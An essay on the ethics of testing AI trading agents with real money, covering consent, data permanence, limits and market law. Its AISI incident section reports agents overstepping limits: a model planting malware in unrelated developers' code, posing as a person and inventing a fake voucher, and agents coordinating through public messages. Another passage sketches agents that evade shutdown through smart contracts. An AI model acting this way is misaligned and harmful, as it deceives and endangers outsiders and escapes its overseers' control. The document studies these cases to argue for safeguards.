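The people who fund an agent take the most obvious risk, but its trading partners can lose money too. In perpetual futures, one trader's gains before fees are other traders' losses. Qwen finished Alpha Arena's first season $2,232 ahead after paying $1,654 in fees, so the traders on the other side of its contracts lost about $3,900. Most of the money lost by the four unprofitable models went to other traders and the exchange. Ranking models by profit therefore also roughly ranks them by how much they took from outsiders, and a model that ranks high may have done more harm than one that ranks low.

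An agent's gains don't always harm other people, though. Someone who sells ETH to an agent may want the cash, and arbitrage helps later traders by bringing two prices together. People who bet on an open exchange also accept that a better-informed trader may beat them, but the victim of a sandwich attack hasn't agreed to a comparable risk.

Token buyers can lose money without dealing with the agent. For example, anyone who held the token named after Lobstar Wilde was exposed to the agent's mistaken giveaway. An operator can't prevent this by refusing to issue a token, because strangers can create one, as they did in that case. Bystanders who don't trade can also lose time or security, as software maintainers found during a 2026 hacking test.

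### Applying the Menlo principles

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing. It has four principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and considering others the research affects indirectly. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing it against the likely benefit. Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law, being open about methods and taking responsibility for the results.

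These principles are not legally binding. US rules requiring ethics board review mostly cover federally funded research, so a private company that runs a trading contest usually doesn't need a board's approval.

| Principle | Researchers' own money | Users' money | Agent allowed to exploit others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Trading partners accept ordinary market risk, but not deception | Users need to understand the risk and be able to leave | Victims can't consent, because a warning would spoil the test |
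| Beneficence | The budget limits the funders' loss | Losses fall on people who may misjudge the odds | The test works only if someone loses |
| Justice | The people who want the knowledge pay for it | Users pay, while the operator gets data and perhaps fees | Strangers pay and get nothing |
| Law and public interest | Market-abuse rules still apply | Rules on managing other people's money may apply too | Fraud and manipulation laws may apply |

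Beneficence also rules out trials that are too short to answer their question. Alpha Arena's 17-day season put money at risk but showed almost nothing about which model was the best trader. It was easier to defend as a study of how the models traded.

Researchers have little reason to let an agent exploit strangers because they have good alternatives. Wen and colleagues tested their attack bots on past blocks, and Xiao and colleagues ran their exploits only on copies of blockchains. A live attack would also show whether rivals act first, but researchers can study that by watching existing bots. Researchers who did attack strangers could use the ledger to calculate each victim's loss and repay it. A refund would reduce the harm, but it wouldn't make up for the lack of consent, and it might come too late for someone who needed the money that day.

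Rescuing funds from a faulty contract is a harder case. When Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developer of one such contract, someone could have taken the money before the attacker did and returned it to its owners. But a rescuer takes property without permission, and a failed attempt in a public mempool shows the flaw to every bot watching. People, rather than the agent under test, should decide whether to attempt a rescue.

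### Consent in DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro is a fairly good example of consent to financial risk. Its users knew their money was at risk and their settings were public, and they could withdraw unspent ETH. Their trading partners had also joined the event, which is rare in a live market.

Users who agree to risk money have not necessarily agreed to be studied. Barton and colleagues grouped vaults by the language of their owners' strategies and found that the mainly Chinese-language vaults were profitable more often than the English-language ones. They warn that the groups also differed in activity and in how specific their strategies were. They describe the event's logs as possible material for training future models. Users might have agreed to both uses, but the paper's ethics section doesn't mention separate permission for them or review by an outside board. It covers only what users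 knew about money and publicity.

Users also need to know who profits from their trades. The 2% protocol fee came to roughly $400,000 on about $20 million of trading. An operator that keeps such a fee earns more when agents trade more, and DXRG's changes to the prompt before launch made agents more willing to invest. This is a reason to disclose who receives the fees, though it doesn't show that fees motivated the changes. If DXRG repeats the event, telling users that about five in six vaults failed to make a profit would also make their consent better informed.

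### Leaving a permanent record

Owners could withdraw their remaining money from DX Terminal Pro, but they could not have their data deleted, because the addresses, settings, strategies and trades stay on the blockchain. In most studies, participants who leave can ask the researchers to delete their data. The strategy box accepted ordinary language, so a user could have written about savings, debts or family. A single payment from an exchange account can be enough for investigators to link an address to its owner.

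Under EU data-protection law, people can withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful, and the separate right to have data erased has an exception for research that deletion would seriously impair. But nobody can delete data from a public blockchain, even when that exception doesn't apply.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. In that draft, the board advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles, and said that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the rules. The board can revise guidelines after consultation, so researchers planning a trial should check the version in force.

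Researchers could keep the written strategies on their own servers and publish only a hash of each one combined with a long random string. If a participant left, the researchers would delete the text and the string, and the remaining hash would reveal practically nothing. But nobody could then check that participant's trades against the instructions, which would weaken the evidence. The trades would also still be public, and a new wallet helps hide who made them only if its funding can't be traced to the participant's other accounts.

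### A test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The exercise did not involve blockchains, but like researchers who test with real money, AISI connected agents to the real world to get a realistic result. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. The other run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

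In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to break into a small test network, but the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. The model noticed a test machine contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project belonged to unrelated developers. Mythos 5 emailed them posing as a person, then invented a second person to vouch for its code. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The developers never accepted the code, and the model was still pressing them when it used up its budget.

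AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but people who had not agreed to be involved had to defend themselves against the model. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Staff did not notice them until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

One agent also left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Agents on a public blockchain could do the same, since they can read every transaction earlier agents made. Runs that researchers treat as independent may therefore influence one another.

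AISI and Anthropic both later replayed the attack without internet access. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They edited its progress summary to show that the developer was a real person. With 16 such edits, the model still attacked every time, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

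Warnings seem to work best before a model has committed to a plan. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, similar edits raised the share of replays in which the model stopped from 2% to only 5%. Even the best of these edits left an attack rate of 12% or 13%, which is far too high for an agent that controls money.

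Newer models did better in AISI's simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much the models' behaviour had really improved. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

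Experts disagreed about the original exercise, but both Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had concerns about its monitoring. In Scientific American, Hobbhahn called the exercise "good science and reasonable practice". Martin said, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI has since accepted Martin's criticism that the exercise lacked supervision.

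Checking afterwards is a poor substitute for precautions taken beforehand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models reached real systems after evaluators had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case from January, which Anthropic found in August. A delay of seven months would give a thief plenty of time to move stolen cryptocurrency.

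### Agents that nobody can stop

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that wallets and smart contracts let AI agents cause harm in ways that bank accounts don't. A bank can block a payment, reverse it or identify the customer, but they argue that on a blockchain it may be impossible to stop a harmful agent's transactions or trace them to the agent. Smart contracts also pay automatically, so an agent could recruit accomplices who have no reason to trust it.

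In Marino and Juels's main example, a user tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The user can shut down the agent, but the contract keeps taking money from new victims. They then imagine the agent betting the proceeds on the deaths of politicians and publishing a contract that pays for assassinations and could still pay someone after the agent was gone.

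The later steps of this scenario are speculative, and the paper doesn't measure how often agents do anything similar. But the basic mechanism is real, because a smart contract doesn't depend on the program that created it. Marino and Juels overstate the case when they write that accounts can never be frozen, since Arbitrum's Security Council froze the KelpDAO thief's ETH. They later acknowledge that the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze funds, and that criminals often expose themselves when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

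Allen and colleagues also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents or rogue smart contracts", but they treat which threats are realistic as a research question. Juels co-edited their survey, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

A language model is easier to stop than a smart contract, because it needs a powerful computer and whoever runs that computer can switch it off. But Marino and Juels point to a version of ElizaOS that can run in trusted hardware on a decentralised network, where no single host can switch it off. Although a wallet whose key exists only inside trusted hardware provides the best evidence that an agent made its own trades, it can also keep the operator from intervening. A better design would let people pause the agent and recover the money without letting them choose its trades, much as DX Terminal Pro's vaults did.

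### What limits can contain

Spending caps, lists of permitted contracts and pause buttons help a great deal if code outside the model enforces them, but each one covers less than it seems to. People usually respond to these warnings by saying that such limits keep the danger small. Marino and Juels themselves recommend similar measures, along with approval by several signers and emergency switches in contracts.

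Limiting the size of each trade doesn't limit the total loss. DX Terminal Pro's strictest setting let an agent use 5% of its ETH at a time. Buying a token and selling it cost about 4.5% of the amount traded in fees, or 0.23% of the vault. An agent that was called 12 times an hour and traded every time could buy and sell 144 times a day and lose about 28% of the vault, even if prices never moved. A limit on cumulative losses would prevent this.

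A spending cap limits an agent's losses but doesn't prevent theft, because stealing from a faulty contract may cost little more than the transaction fee. A list of permitted contracts is a much better defence against theft, but it works only for wallets that the operator controls. Anyone can create a new wallet without permission, so an agent with open internet access could try to set one up outside the limits. Operators therefore need to restrict its network access as well.

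Pausing an agent can make matters worse if it holds a leveraged position, because the price keeps moving while nobody manages the risk. A stop procedure has to specify who will close the position and how. No stop procedure can recover a payment from a stranger who won't return it, remove a harmful contract that has no shutdown function, or make people forget what they have read on the ledger.

### Market manipulation and liability

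The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) bans market manipulation, which includes trades and orders likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had a legitimate reason. An agent could meet that definition by trading with itself, even if nobody had told it to. The ban covers crypto-assets that are admitted to trading on a platform, or for which someone has requested admission, even when the trade itself happens elsewhere. It can therefore apply to ETH trades on a decentralised exchange, but may not apply to trades in a memecoin that no platform has listed.

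In the United States, Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) bans deceptive or manipulative schemes in commodity and derivatives markets, whether intentional or reckless. A court can assess an operator's state of mind more easily than a model's. Someone who gave an agent money and ignored signs that it was manipulating prices would struggle to claim they had taken reasonable care.

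The rules also depend on the token. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission issued joint guidance in March 2026 that sorts tokens into five categories and classifies 16 as digital commodities. A judge acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers in November 2026, a year after their mistrial, but the charges were wire fraud and money laundering, not market manipulation, so the case doesn't settle how these rules apply to agents.

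Running identical agents is a good way to measure how much luck affects results, but it can create a legal problem. On an exchange that matches buyers with sellers, two of the agents might trade with each other, putting one operator on both sides of the trade, as in wash trading. The operator can reduce this risk by blocking trades between its own accounts.

Wu writes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but don't settle the case of agents from anonymous developers on decentralised infrastructure. A research group that publishes its name and accounts can't rely on that gap. Its terms of use may warn users that the event is experimental, but they don't bind outsiders who never accepted them. If the group manages users' money, it may also need a licence. MiCA, for example, requires authorisation to manage crypto portfolios for clients.

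### When a real-money test is defensible

A real-money test is defensible if it meets these conditions:

1. The question depends on live prices or on how outsiders react, and the test is large enough to answer it. Other questions belong on a forked chain or in paper trading.
2. The money belongs to the researchers, or to people who know the likely results, have agreed separately to the research and can leave. Each person's total loss has a limit, and the operator earns nothing extra when agents trade more.
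3. Code outside the model restricts the agent to listed contracts and websites. The agent can't message strangers, issue tokens, deploy contracts or open new wallets.
4. Somebody watches while the agent runs and has already practised stopping it and closing its positions.
5. Personal information and written instructions stay off the blockchain.
6. The researchers fix the accounts, rules and end date in advance. If publishing them would invite attacks, they publish a hash and disclose the details afterwards.
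7. Outsiders can reach the researchers, who have set aside money for compensation and taken legal advice on the tokens and countries involved.

A study of whether attackers learn to predict an agent's trades could meet all seven. It requires a live market because a forked chain has no real attackers. The researchers could put $500 of their own money into each of ten wallets and let the agent make ordinary purchases for 30 days in a few small pools, where even modest orders move the price. Without borrowing, they could lose at most $5,000, and attackers would profit only from people who had agreed to the risk.
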